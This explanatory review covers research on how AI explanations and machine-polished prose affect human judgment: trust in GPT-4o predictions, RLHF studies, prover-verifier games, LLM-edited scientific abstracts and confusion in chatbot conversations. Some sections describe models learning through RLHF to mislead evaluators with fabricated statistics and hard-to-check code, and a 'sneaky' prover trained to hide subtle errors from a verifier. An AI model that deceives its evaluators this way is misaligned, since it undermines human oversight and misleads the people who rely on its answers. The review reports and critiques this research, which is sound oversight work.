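Average accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups (p = 0.44). People followed GPT-4o's predictions more often with a plain explanation than with none, and the propaganda did not increase this further. An exploratory analysis found that much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions, as we would expect if accuracy didn't change. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so if explanations had raised acceptance of right and wrong predictions by 5 percentage points each, accuracy would have risen by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5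 = 2 points. Accuracy would have stayed the same only if acceptance of wrong predictions had risen more than twice as much as acceptance of right ones. But an experiment of this size could easily miss a 2-point change, so accuracy may have changed a little.

People who read the propaganda took longer to decide. About 23% of those who saw either persuasive style predicted more accurately than GPT-4o, compared with about 31% of the rest, but this difference was not statistically significant.

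Like Kim's results, these show that explanations led people to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. The lack of an effect on accuracy is harder to compare with the other experiments because the task was different. Participants had the facts in front of them and could make their own prediction without reading the explanation. They also learned after each decision whether they had been right, so they could work out how far to trust GPT-4o. Kim's participants got no feedback of this kind.

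A prediction could be wrong even when the argument for it was reasonable. A student who studies regularly, rarely misses school and has never failed a class will probably pass, and an explanation that lists those facts gives good reasons even if the student then fails. A careful reader could not catch this error from the text alone, unlike the wrong conclusions in the SAP experiment.

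## Training for approval and training for checkability

Readers in these experiments judged text from models that had already been trained, but two other research teams varied the training itself and measured whether people became better or worse at judging the models' output. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) rewarded models for output that looked right, and people accepted more wrong answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model for correct solutions that a much smaller model could check, and people judged those solutions more accurately as training went on. Both teams used models that are now old, and a later critique considerably weakens the first result.

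### Rewarded for looking right

In Wen and colleagues' reading task, a model based on Llama-2-7B answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. The researchers ran RLHF twice, once with a reward model trained on people's verdicts on such arguments and once with one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena.

For the second task, a model based on Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote short Python programs. There were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest of the problem's tests (out of 34 on average). This reward was meant to imitate people, who in a pilot study had tried only two or three simple tests per program. It predicted an evaluator's verdict nearly as well as another evaluator's verdict did (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63).

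Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the arguments. They could consult the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

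| | Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Mistaken verdicts before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Mistaken verdicts after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

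The models' real accuracy hardly improved. It fell by 1.8 points when the reward came from Arena votes, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards shape a model's behaviour. The last two rows of the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. In the first column, evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF.

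At 250 words a minute, a reader would get through about a fifth of the passage in the three minutes allowed, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the argument or hunt for the relevant lines. They tried no less hard when judging the model's output after RLHF. They used the full three minutes both before and after, and the students wrote slightly more tests for the post-RLHF programs. But the experiment can't show whether readers with more time would be fooled as often.

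### How the arguments and programs changed

For one question, the model had to choose whether redirecting funds towards open-access journals could improve the publications or would bring publishers more money. It wrongly chose the second answer both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, it argued from general claims about subscriptions and fees. Afterwards, it cited studies that put the benefit to the British and American economies in the billions, and an evaluator agreed with it because of these statistics. Wen and colleagues describe the statistics as fabricated. Even real ones would not have supported the answer, because a benefit to the economy doesn't show that publishers would earn more. The figures distract from this gap in the argument.

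The model also became more consistent. Before RLHF, it sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which made the error easier to notice. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues described above, people were less likely to agree with wrong answers that contradicted themselves, so RLHF may have removed a useful warning sign.

After RLHF, the programs were harder to read. They had more complicated branching and fewer helper functions, small named pieces of code that a reader can check one at a time. Wrong programs had usually failed the first test an evaluator tried, but after RLHF they could pass all the evaluator's tests. In one pair, the evaluator's tests exposed only the earlier program, even though it passed 58.3% of the official tests and the later one passed only 26.8%.

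Length may have played a part, but Wen and colleagues don't report whether the arguments got longer. In the open-access example, the later argument has more than 150 words and the earlier one about 100. Most of the extra words are quotations, which aren't padding because cutting them would remove claims. The study therefore provides evidence about persuasive content, but little about length and none about padding.

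### A model that could not see the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that, during RLHF, the reading model usually couldn't have determined the right answer. The code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

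They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They reran only the version with the reward from Arena votes and did not repeat the human study, so we don't know whether the corrected training would also have made the remaining wrong answers more convincing.

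Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that the restrictions were deliberate, because real evaluators also have limited time and information. Chandna and colleagues reply that Wen's paper never mentions the restrictions. That is a serious omission in a paper that claims to study a standard form of RLHF. The human results still show that a model can learn to fool people more often when it is rewarded for sounding right and has little chance of being right, but they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. *The Policy Cliff* treats the experiment as confirmation of its theory, so that part of its case is also weaker.

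The programming task had a related flaw, in that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have encouraged denser code. If so, the programs were hard to check because they were too compressed rather than padded.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) adds evidence that doesn't depend on Wen's code. It tested RLHF-trained versions of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b from an earlier study and reports that RLHF systematically made their output more indifferent to truth.

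### Helpful and sneaky provers

*Checkability* is how easily a reader can verify the steps of a written solution. Kirchner and colleagues, working at OpenAI, tried to train for it with a *prover-verifier game*, an idea that other researchers had proposed in 2021. One model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker one, the verifier, judges them. Both came from the GPT-4 family, but developers had spent about a thousand times as much computing power on pretraining the prover. The problems were grade-school arithmetic with known answers. Each round had three steps:

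1. The verifier studies right and wrong solutions to the same problem and learns to give the right ones higher scores. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, as a reward model does, but the known answers take the place of raters' choices.
2. The prover writes new solutions through reinforcement learning. Half the time its instructions tell it to be helpful, and it earns most for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. The rest of the time they tell it to slip in a subtle flaw, and it earns most for *incorrect* solutions that the verifier scores highly. Kirchner and colleagues call this role "sneaky".
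3. The new solutions, including those that fooled the verifier, join the training material for the next round's verifier. Both models then go back to their original state and start again.

Training aims to produce a prover whose correct solutions the verifier accepts, and a verifier that rejects any incorrect solution a similar prover could write. Kirchner and colleagues proved that an ideal version of the game, which real models only approximate, has an equilibrium exactly when both conditions hold.

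The prover's reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for its batch. Solutions at or below the average earn −1. A solution above the average earns the difference if it suits the prover's role (correct when helpful, incorrect when sneaky) and loses that amount if it doesn't. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions with scores of 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which average 1. The first earns 1.5 if it is correct, and the second earns −0.5 if it is wrong. The last two earn −1 even if they are correct. A correct solution that fails to convince the verifier therefore earns less than a wrong one that is mildly convincing.

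A reward that put correctness first worked less well than this one. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that with that reward, the helpful and sneaky solutions came to differ in style, so the verifier could learn to tell them apart without checking any arithmetic.

### How old is Shawna's father?

One of the problems says that Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. How old is he? A solution with steps that a reader can check might be:

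> Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9 years old. Her father is 5 × 9 = 45.

A solution could also assert the result in fluent prose:

> By considering how the three ages relate to one another, and working carefully from the youngest person to the oldest, we can establish that Shawna's father is 45.

Suppose the model multiplies by five both times. The first solution becomes "Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 years old. Her father is 5 × 15 = 75", and anyone who checks the problem can see that the first five should be a three. In the second solution only the final number changes, so the reader has to solve the problem to find out that it is wrong. That takes a few seconds here, but with a harder problem the reader may not be able to do it.

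*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI's summary of the research, includes an example of how the sneaky prover's errors changed between rounds. In the first round, it wrote that 5 × 9 is 36, which a reader can reject without looking at the problem. By the third round, its multiplications were all correct, but it had misinterpreted the question.

Checkable solutions aren't necessarily short. Before the game began, the prover solved this problem in about 20 words. The helpful version used about 90 words after one round and 70 after five. Spelling out where each number comes from may help a hurried reader, but announcements between steps, such as "Then, we need to calculate Shawna's current age", look like padding that an editor could cut. Kirchner and colleagues didn't test the same steps with and without these announcements.

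A verifier that was too weak led to much worse padding. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, the prover's solution to the same problem opened with a string of sentences like "Let us explain about some useful concepts" and ended with the answer that somebody had paid 385 dollars.

### Forty-five seconds per solution

Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. After dropping four people who did no better than chance, they had almost 16,000 verdicts.

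For comparison, they also trained a prover on correctness alone, using a program that checked only the final answer. Its solutions grew longer as it began solving each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. According to OpenAI, people checking these highly optimised solutions made nearly twice as many errors as they did on less optimised ones, and took longer. Because the solutions had become both longer and harder to understand, the result doesn't show the effect of length alone.

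People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, they judged them about as well as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. So the game let the model solve many more problems while keeping its solutions about as easy to check as they were at the start.

The paper also reports that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. This finding is less certain because it comes from a pilot study with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have grown tired or learned from practice. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. The pilot also included solutions from a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier, and people's accuracy on those did not change significantly over three rounds.

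That last version of the training is the most like Wen's reading task, since both reward only another model's approval. In each round, researchers let the prover exploit the verifier until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct, then trained the next verifier on the results. Wen's reward models never got such corrections. The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove that this explains their results, but it suggests that checking by a model is useful only if the checker keeps getting corrections from outside the game.

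### The cost in accuracy

Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the helpful prover answered about 60% of the problems correctly, compared with 80% for the prover trained on correctness alone. OpenAI says the helpful prover kept half of the improvement, which would put the starting model at around 40%. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference between the two provers a *legibility tax* and say they may have overestimated it, because the same text had to serve as both the prover's working and its explanation to the verifier.

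Kim and Lee separated training for correctness from training for checkability. One model, the solver, is trained only to get the answer right. A second, the translator, rewrites the solver's working so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. With Llama-2-7b-chat on similar problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A prover trained in roughly Kirchner's way reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that this prover could not reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the gap.

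The translated solutions generally became shorter and better organised over the rounds, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people. Such a test matters because the translator also has to present the solver's wrong answers, which were 43% of the total in this case. If it makes those as persuasive as the right ones, readers could mistake wrong answers for right ones, as Wen's evaluators did.

### Can a small model stand in for a reader?

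The game needs problems with known answers, such as school arithmetic, at least during training. Most business plans and policy recommendations don't have known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many kinds of checkable problems would write more clearly about other things too, but they used only one set of problems. The solutions were also short enough to judge in 45 seconds. A reader with an hour might find the error even in a messy solution, which would reduce the benefit of the training. A long report could increase the benefit, because readers have less time for each claim.

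The verifier is also only a substitute for a person. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that prover-verifier games have mainly been a way to train models, and analyses what happens when a fallible person questions a trained model.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested whether small models could finish a problem when given the opening part of a larger model's reasoning. Longer reasoning generally helped them more (a correlation of 0.68). In mathematics, the reasoning that helped small models most was also the easiest for them to check. On graduate-level science questions, this relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, probably because a small model can't check facts it doesn't know. Roytburg and colleagues warn that people may need something different from reasoning than small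 models do.

Some evidence suggests that text that is useful to a model can be hard for people to understand. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that DeepSeek R1's long reasoning was the best material for training other models, but people rated it the hardest to understand. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports that the mental load of reading it was 4.59 on a five-point scale. However, learning from a text differs from checking it, and the contractors in Kirchner's study judged solutions more accurately as the prover learned to write for a small model.

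## Polished writing as a sign of quality in scientific papers

Even a clearly written argument takes time to check. A journal editor with fifty submissions, or a scientist choosing which of the week's new papers to read, has to make a first judgement before checking the arguments, and the quality of the prose is one of the few things they can see at a glance.

One reason to pay attention to polish is known as the signalling argument. Polished prose used to take many hours, and researchers who took that much trouble over the writing had probably taken trouble over the research too, so polish was weak evidence of care. It stops being evidence if anyone can produce it in seconds, because careless researchers will then have it as often as careful ones.

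Suppose an editor receives 100 careful papers and 100 careless ones, and that 60 of the careful papers and 30 of the careless ones are well written. A well-written paper then has a 67% chance of being careful (60 out of 90). If chatbots raise those numbers to 90 and 80, the chance falls to 53% (90 out of 170), barely above the 50% chance for any paper in the pile. Good prose then becomes almost useless as a sign of care. It would become a sign of carelessness only if careless papers were well written more often than careful ones.

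### How many papers go through a model

The damage to the signal depends partly on how many authors use models. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) compared how often words appeared in biomedical abstracts with the frequencies that earlier years would predict, using 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They adapted the method from studies of the COVID-19 pandemic, which used the same kind of comparison to estimate excess deaths.

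For each word, they took the share of abstracts that contained it in 2021 and 2022 and extended any upward trend to 2024. If a word appeared in 10% of abstracts in 2021 and 11% in 2022, they would expect 13% in 2024. The share of 2024 abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. Unless something else made the word more popular, language models must have edited at least 5.2% of abstracts. The true share is higher because models also edit abstracts without adding "potential".

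Looking for several words at once raises this minimum. A set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%, and a separate set of ten common ones, including "crucial", "insights" and "comprehensive", gave 13.4%. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two and concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024, or about 200,000 papers a year. The words that became more common in 2024 were nearly all stylistic, whereas those that became more common during the pandemic were nearly all about subject matter, such as "remdesivir". One abstract from 2023 shows the inflated style, calling for a "comprehensive grasp of the intricate interplay" between its two subjects.

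The method misses authors who delete such words. Its minimum estimate was about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Native speakers may use models less, or they may be better at spotting and removing unnatural wording.

Two members of the same team have since produced a higher estimate. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, point out that the gap between a word's actual and expected use understates how many abstracts models have edited. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. Even if models put "these" in every abstract they edited, a third of those abstracts would have contained it anyway, so a 17-point gap means that models edited at least 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%, of abstracts.

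By analyzing many words at once, they estimate that by December 2025 models had helped with 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers. A paper counts even if a model edited only one paragraph, so these figures don't show how much of the text is machine-written or padded. They also depend on projecting the vocabulary of 2018–2022 forward to 2025, and authors may have picked up some of the words from reading. Still, the estimates fit a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of respondents said they used models for help with writing.

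### Two million preprints

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, December 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues tested whether readers can still judge anything about a paper's quality from its style. They collected preprints (papers that authors post online, usually before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024: 1.2 million from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology) and 676,000 from SSRN (mainly social science and law).

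To infer which authors had used a model, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and compared word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites. They then estimated the share of sentences in each later abstract that a model had altered. They classed a paper as assisted if the estimate was above 10%.

After their first assisted paper, authors posted 36% more preprints on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN, relative to authors with no assisted papers. By a simpler calculation, the increase was between half a paper and one paper per year. Models may not have caused all of it. The detector can flag only authors who post something, so authors in a productive period are more likely to enter the assisted group. Kusumegi and colleagues left out the month of the first assisted paper, which removes the most obvious part of the bias, but a productive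 period can last much longer than a month.

They measured the complexity of each abstract with a standard readability formula, reversed so that harder text scores higher:

complexity = 1.015 × words per sentence + 84.6 × syllables per word − 206.835

The formula is much more sensitive to long words than to long sentences. Replacing 18 words in a 150-word abstract with words two syllables longer, such as "utilize" for "use", raises the score by about 20 points. Lengthening the average sentence from 20 to 25 words raises it by 5. The score is a rough measure of inflated vocabulary, although necessary technical terms raise it too. It does not measure padding or total length.

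Assisted abstracts scored higher in all three collections. Kusumegi and colleagues also checked which preprints posted since 2023 had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex abstracts were more likely to have reached one if they showed no sign of a model, but less likely if they were assisted. The percentages in the table show the size of this relationship. They are rough because they are calculated from rounded regression coefficients in the paper's supplement.

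| Change in the odds of publication for 20 points more complexity | Other papers | Assisted papers |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | +8% | −16% |
| arXiv, adjusted for month and field | +4% | −4% |
| bioRxiv | +4% | −8% |
| bioRxiv, adjusted for month and field | +4% | −4% |
| SSRN | +17% | −10% |
| SSRN, adjusted for month and field | +13% | −6% |

The adjustment matters because fields differ in vocabulary and in how fast they publish, and because a preprint posted in May 2024 had hardly any time to get through review. Before the adjustment, an assisted arXiv paper's chance of publication would fall from 50% to about 45% if its abstract were 20 points more complex. After the adjustment, it would fall only to 49%, while an unassisted paper's chance would rise from 50% to 51%. Complexity was a very weak sign of quality even in unassisted papers.

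Kusumegi and colleagues say that the relationship "inverts" for assisted papers. After adjustment, it does differ significantly between the two groups in every collection. But the negative slopes for assisted papers are small, and on bioRxiv and SSRN they could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that complex wording is no longer a good sign in assisted papers, as we would expect from the signalling argument, than that it has become a bad one.

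The researchers found the same pattern in 28,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. Reviewers rate papers from 1 to 10, and the differences were very small. Papers that scored 20 points higher on complexity were rated about 0.1 higher if they were unassisted and 0.06 lower if they were assisted.

Word choice accounts for most of the contrast, which was much weaker for sentence length. Kusumegi and colleagues also found the contrast in promotional words, their closest measure of stylistic inflation. Papers with more of these words did better in review if they were unassisted and worse if they were assisted. Promotional words made up 1.64% of assisted abstracts on arXiv and 0.97% of the others.

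The article concludes that complex machine-written language "often disguises weak scientific contributions". But it measures quality by peer reviewers' decisions, and reviewers accepted the more complex assisted papers less often. If those papers were weak, their prose did not hide it from the reviewers. The prose might still mislead people who read only the abstract, but the study has no data on them. The reviewers may also have recognised a chatbot's style and marked the papers down for it, in which case the lower acceptance rate is weak evidence about the quality of the science.

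### What detection errors could do

Like the increase in output, the link between complexity and publication is a correlation. Authors chose whether to use a model, and those who did may have differed from those who did not in experience, deadlines or the strength of their results. The detector's errors could also affect the comparison in two ways.

If the detector's errors are random, it counts some assisted papers as unassisted and vice versa, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. The true contrast would then be larger than the one in the table. The errors may well be common. On a sample of arXiv papers, the detector's estimates had a correlation of 0.64 with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector. With another detector, based on grammar and style, the correlation was between 0.15 and 0.30, depending on the collection.

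Systematic errors are more worrying because they could create a contrast where none exists. The detector relies on words that GPT-3.5 uses unusually often, so it tends to miss authors who edit those words out. These careful users would be counted as unassisted, leaving the assisted group with a disproportionate number of people who pasted in the chatbot's output unedited.

The assisted group also includes abstracts in which a model altered anywhere from 15% to all of the sentences. The more a model rewrites, the more long words an abstract is likely to contain, so a high complexity score within this group may partly reflect how much the authors relied on the model. If authors who rely on it more also tend to do weaker research, complex abstracts would do worse in review even if no reviewer cared about wording. The regressions can't rule this out because they record only whether an abstract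 was assisted, not how much.

Kusumegi and colleagues got similar results when they rebuilt the detector with a different version of GPT-3.5. This is somewhat reassuring, but both detectors learn from a model's rewrites of old abstracts, so they probably share blind spots. Such estimates also depend heavily on which model and instructions produced the rewrites. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two studies that used this approach on the same collection of computer science abstracts from early 2024 and estimated that 35% and 18% of them were assisted.

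### What readers of scientific text prefer

Two experiments in 2026 gave researchers original and machine-edited versions of the same text, so differences between authors could not affect the comparison.

In the first study, *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) recruited 69 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom held or were working towards a doctorate. The researchers took 150 papers from before ChatGPT and prepared three versions of each abstract: the original, a rewrite by Llama 3.1 8B (a small open model), and one that the same model wrote from the rest of the paper without seeing the original. They instructed the model to write 150 to 200 words in short, direct sentences, so the prompt did not encourage padding.

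Each participant evaluated three papers. For each paper, they rated one version for clarity, trustworthiness and other qualities, then saw all three versions and chose a favourite. They chose the edited version 45% of the time and each of the other two, the original and the fully generated one, 27% to 28% of the time.

The preference for the edited abstract came from the half of the participants who knew which version was which, and who chose it 55% of the time. Among those who had to guess, there was no significant difference between the three versions. Most of the preference may therefore have been for the idea of a human author with a machine editor. One participant wrote that such collaborations "seem consistently better than either the author alone, the LLM alone, or both".

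Participants who weren't told which type of abstract they were reading identified it correctly in 35 of 98 cases (36%), close to the 33% expected from random guessing. One praised a fully generated abstract as the work of "a well educated researcher who has a clear understanding of the problem". It was written by a language model small enough to run on a good laptop. The model had been given the paper, but the comment shows how readily a reader can infer an author's understanding from fluent prose. Participants also complained that abstracts of every type lacked numbers, which polishing can't fix.

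Miletić and Falk (2026) ran the second experiment, a pilot, in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*. They collected ten instructions that colleagues and students gave chatbots to improve their writing, including "Please polish the following text". They then had GPT-3.5 follow these instructions to revise passages from papers published in 2022, mostly from the introductions. Twenty researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language, compared the original and revised versions of 200 passages. Two of them judged each pair without being told which version was which.

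They answered on a scale from −2 (strong preference for the revised passage) to 2 (strong preference for the original):

| | Average preference | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | −0.44 | 0.38 |
| Excitement | −0.25 | 0.26 |
| Authenticity | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| Trustworthiness | −0.08 | 0.10 |

Readers leaned towards the revised passages on every measure, though only slightly on the last two. The result for trustworthiness narrowly missed statistical significance. Some readers strongly favoured the revised passages on trustworthiness and authenticity, while others clearly favoured the originals. In interviews afterwards, five participants were generally negative about machine-assisted writing, although the ratings favoured it overall.

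Participants in the pilot did not know which passages a model had revised, so labels can't explain the preference for clarity, though they could in the first experiment. But Miletić and Falk chose the 200 pairs from those in which the two versions differed most, so everyday editing probably has a smaller effect. GPT-3.5 also often removed references when it revised a passage, which makes the text easier to read but means readers can no longer see where the evidence is.

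Neither experiment tested comprehension. Participants said which text they liked and how clear it seemed, but nobody asked them what the researchers had found or whether the evidence supported it. Readers can find a text clear and still misunderstand the findings. Suppose an abstract says, "Our method made fewer errors than the standard one on two of the five datasets", and a chatbot changes this to "Our method demonstrates robust improvements over the standard approach across diverse datasets". The second sentence sounds better, and many readers might call it clearer, but they would no longer know that the method failed to beat the standard one on three of the five datasets. A better experiment would give each person one of two versions that make the same claims, then ask questions about the findings.

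These studies also provide little evidence about padding, because both compared original text with versions produced by ordinary machine editing, which can change vocabulary, sentence structure and sometimes content at once. They do show that researchers often like the edited text, which matters because editors and reviewers are researchers too.

### Authors writing in a second language

Polished English was an unfair sign of care because it also depended on how good the author was at English. A careful biologist in Seoul could look careless next to a sloppy one in Boston. *Style over Substance?* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which language proficiency and writing style influenced human reviewers. When language models make polished prose easy to produce, editors can infer less from it about an author's care, but they also have one less reason to mark people down for their first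 language.

People who write in a second language seem to use models the most. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that in 2025 models helped with 72% of biomedical papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers, and 37% of papers from countries where most are. Before 2023, papers from the non-native countries used the words that models favour, many of them uncommon, such as "exacerbating", far less often than papers from the native-speaking countries. By 2025 the two groups used them almost equally often.

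Kusumegi and colleagues also found that output increased most for authors likely to be writing in a second language. On bioRxiv and SSRN, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted about 89% more preprints after their first assisted paper. The increase was 40% to 46% for authors with names the researchers classed as Caucasian at institutions in English-speaking countries. The gap was smaller on arXiv, where the first group's increase was either 43.0%, as reported in the article, or 37.7%, as reported in the supplement. Names are a crude guide to first language, and an increase in the number of papers doesn't show that their quality improved. But we would expect this pattern if writing in English had been slowing these researchers down.

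Editing can help readers as well as authors by fixing grammar that hid a sentence's meaning, but models often change more than the grammar. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied 21.36 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024 and found that in 2024 the vocabulary became sharply more complex while the sentence structure became simpler. The change was greatest among authors working in non-native English contexts. Lin and colleagues think it helps these authors meet the demands of English-language journals, but may also move scientific writing further from the language of the general public. An author who wants only the first effect could ask the model to correct only the grammar, although models don't always keep to such limits, as an earlier section described.

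If readers start to treat certain kinds of prose as a sign of AI, they may also suspect second-language authors of using it. In the experiment by Akpinar and colleagues, one participant read an abstract that a person had written before ChatGPT existed. The participant first thought a non-native speaker had written it, then decided that perhaps a model had.

Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer learn much from the prose will rely more on the reputation of the author or the university, which would undo much of what second-language authors have gained. They suggest that models could help by checking methods and claims, but a model reviewer may be no better at ignoring style. According to *Style over Substance?*, recent studies suggest that paraphrasing a paper can substantially change the score a model gives it. If journals adopt such reviewers, authors will have a new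 reason to polish their prose.

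## The cost to readers in chats, offices and clinics

Journal editors who can't judge a paper from its prose can send it to reviewers, but people who get a machine-written answer from a chatbot, report from a colleague or message from their doctor usually have to work through it alone. To find out how this affects them, researchers have searched chat histories for signs of confusion, asked office workers how much time they lost, and timed doctors through the software they use.

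### Conversations that went wrong

In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), all of the British consultancy Stripe Partners, looked for problems in ordinary conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini. They used chat histories from July to October 2025 that 2,626 Americans had agreed to share for payment. They split the histories by topic and kept about 43,100 conversations about finance and 41,500 about health. About 97% of these were with ChatGPT.

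Chat histories don't record whether people understood, so Wang and colleagues counted two things people do when an answer hasn't worked. One is to repeat a prompt. A program removed common words, then compared each prompt with all the earlier ones in the conversation. It counted a repeat if their similarity was at least 0.72:

similarity = max(similarity of the two strings, shared words / all different words in the two prompts, 0.85 × shared words / different words in the shorter prompt)

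This catches people who rephrase a question, but it can also flag those who are making progress. If someone types "Roth IRA" (an American retirement account) and later "Roth IRA withdrawal rules", both words of the shorter prompt appear in the longer one, so the similarity is 0.85 and the program counts a repeat.

The other sign of trouble is a request for clarification. Wang and colleagues trained a small language model to recognise messages such as "I don't get your answer" and to separate them from questions about the subject, such as "what does this term mean". It scored 0.971 in testing, where 1 is perfect. But the training and test messages came from the same mixture of real examples and ones written by GPT-5.5, so the model may do less well on real conversations.

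The researchers then measured five features of the chatbot's answers, using only the part of the conversation before the trouble began:

- *Length* is the average number of words per answer.
- *Readability* is the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is higher for shorter words and sentences.
- *Vocabulary* is a score for how long a text keeps using new words. A program counts words until fewer than 72% of them are different, starts again, and averages the lengths of these stretches.
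- *Density* is the number of nouns, verbs and adjectives divided by the number of other words.
- *Formatting* is the number of headings, list items, bold phrases and similar elements per 30 words.

The density score is a poor measure of how much a reader learns from an answer, because none of its five features measures padding. "Launch timing is a pivotal consideration for any product", from the padded answer in the first section, scores 2, while "The carts stick together, so they have the same velocity", which gives a reason, scores 1.

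The table shows how the odds of each kind of trouble changed with one more unit of each feature. A ratio below 1 means the odds fell. The units differ, so the rows can't be compared.

| Odds ratio | Repeats, finance | Repeats, health | Clarification, finance | Clarification, health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (one word) | 0.997 | 0.997 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Readability (one point) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
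| Vocabulary (one point) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Density (one point) | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| Formatting (one element per 30 words) | 1.10 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The odds ratio of 0.997 applies to every additional word, so if answers are 100 words longer, the odds of a repeated prompt are 0.997 to the power of 100, or about 0.74, times as high. On average, people who got longer answers repeated themselves less. In health conversations, heavily formatted answers went with more of one sign of trouble, repeated prompts, but less of the other, requests for clarification.

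Wang and colleagues conclude that length has no fixed relationship with difficulty, because its effect depended on the answer's other features, most clearly vocabulary. More varied vocabulary was associated with fewer repeated prompts when answers were short, but the difference shrank as answers got longer, and in finance it had disappeared by about 600 words. The paper's rounded coefficients imply that 20 more points of vocabulary variety lowered the predicted odds of a repeated prompt by roughly 15% for a 100-word answer and roughly 10% for a 300-word one. The pattern was statistically significant in both finance and health.

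One possible reason is that repetition lowers an answer's vocabulary score, so a low score may sometimes be a sign of padding. In a long answer, a high score may mean the answer covers many different things, which gives the reader more to take in. Wang and colleagues didn't test either idea.

In finance, Wang and colleagues also found that users asked for clarification more often as answers got longer if the answers were dense, and less often if they weren't. That makes sense if readers can absorb only so much at once. But requests also rose with length when answers were easy to read by the Flesch score, and fell when they were hard to read. Wang and colleagues suggest that many simple sentences together may still be demanding. Or perhaps people who are already struggling ask for long, simple explanations and continue to struggle. Neither pattern appeared in clarification requests about health.

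The type of task mattered too. In finance, the odds of a repeated prompt were 2.13 times as high in conversations involving complex research, and 0.81 times as high in those involving simple fact lookup. When people were trying to learn something, the odds of a request for clarification were 2.57 times as high. Difficult tasks probably lead to both long answers and confusion. The analysis controls for task type, but a model assigned the types, and its scores in testing were only about 0.7 out of 1. People asking for a piece of writing also repeated their prompts more often, perhaps because they wanted another draft.

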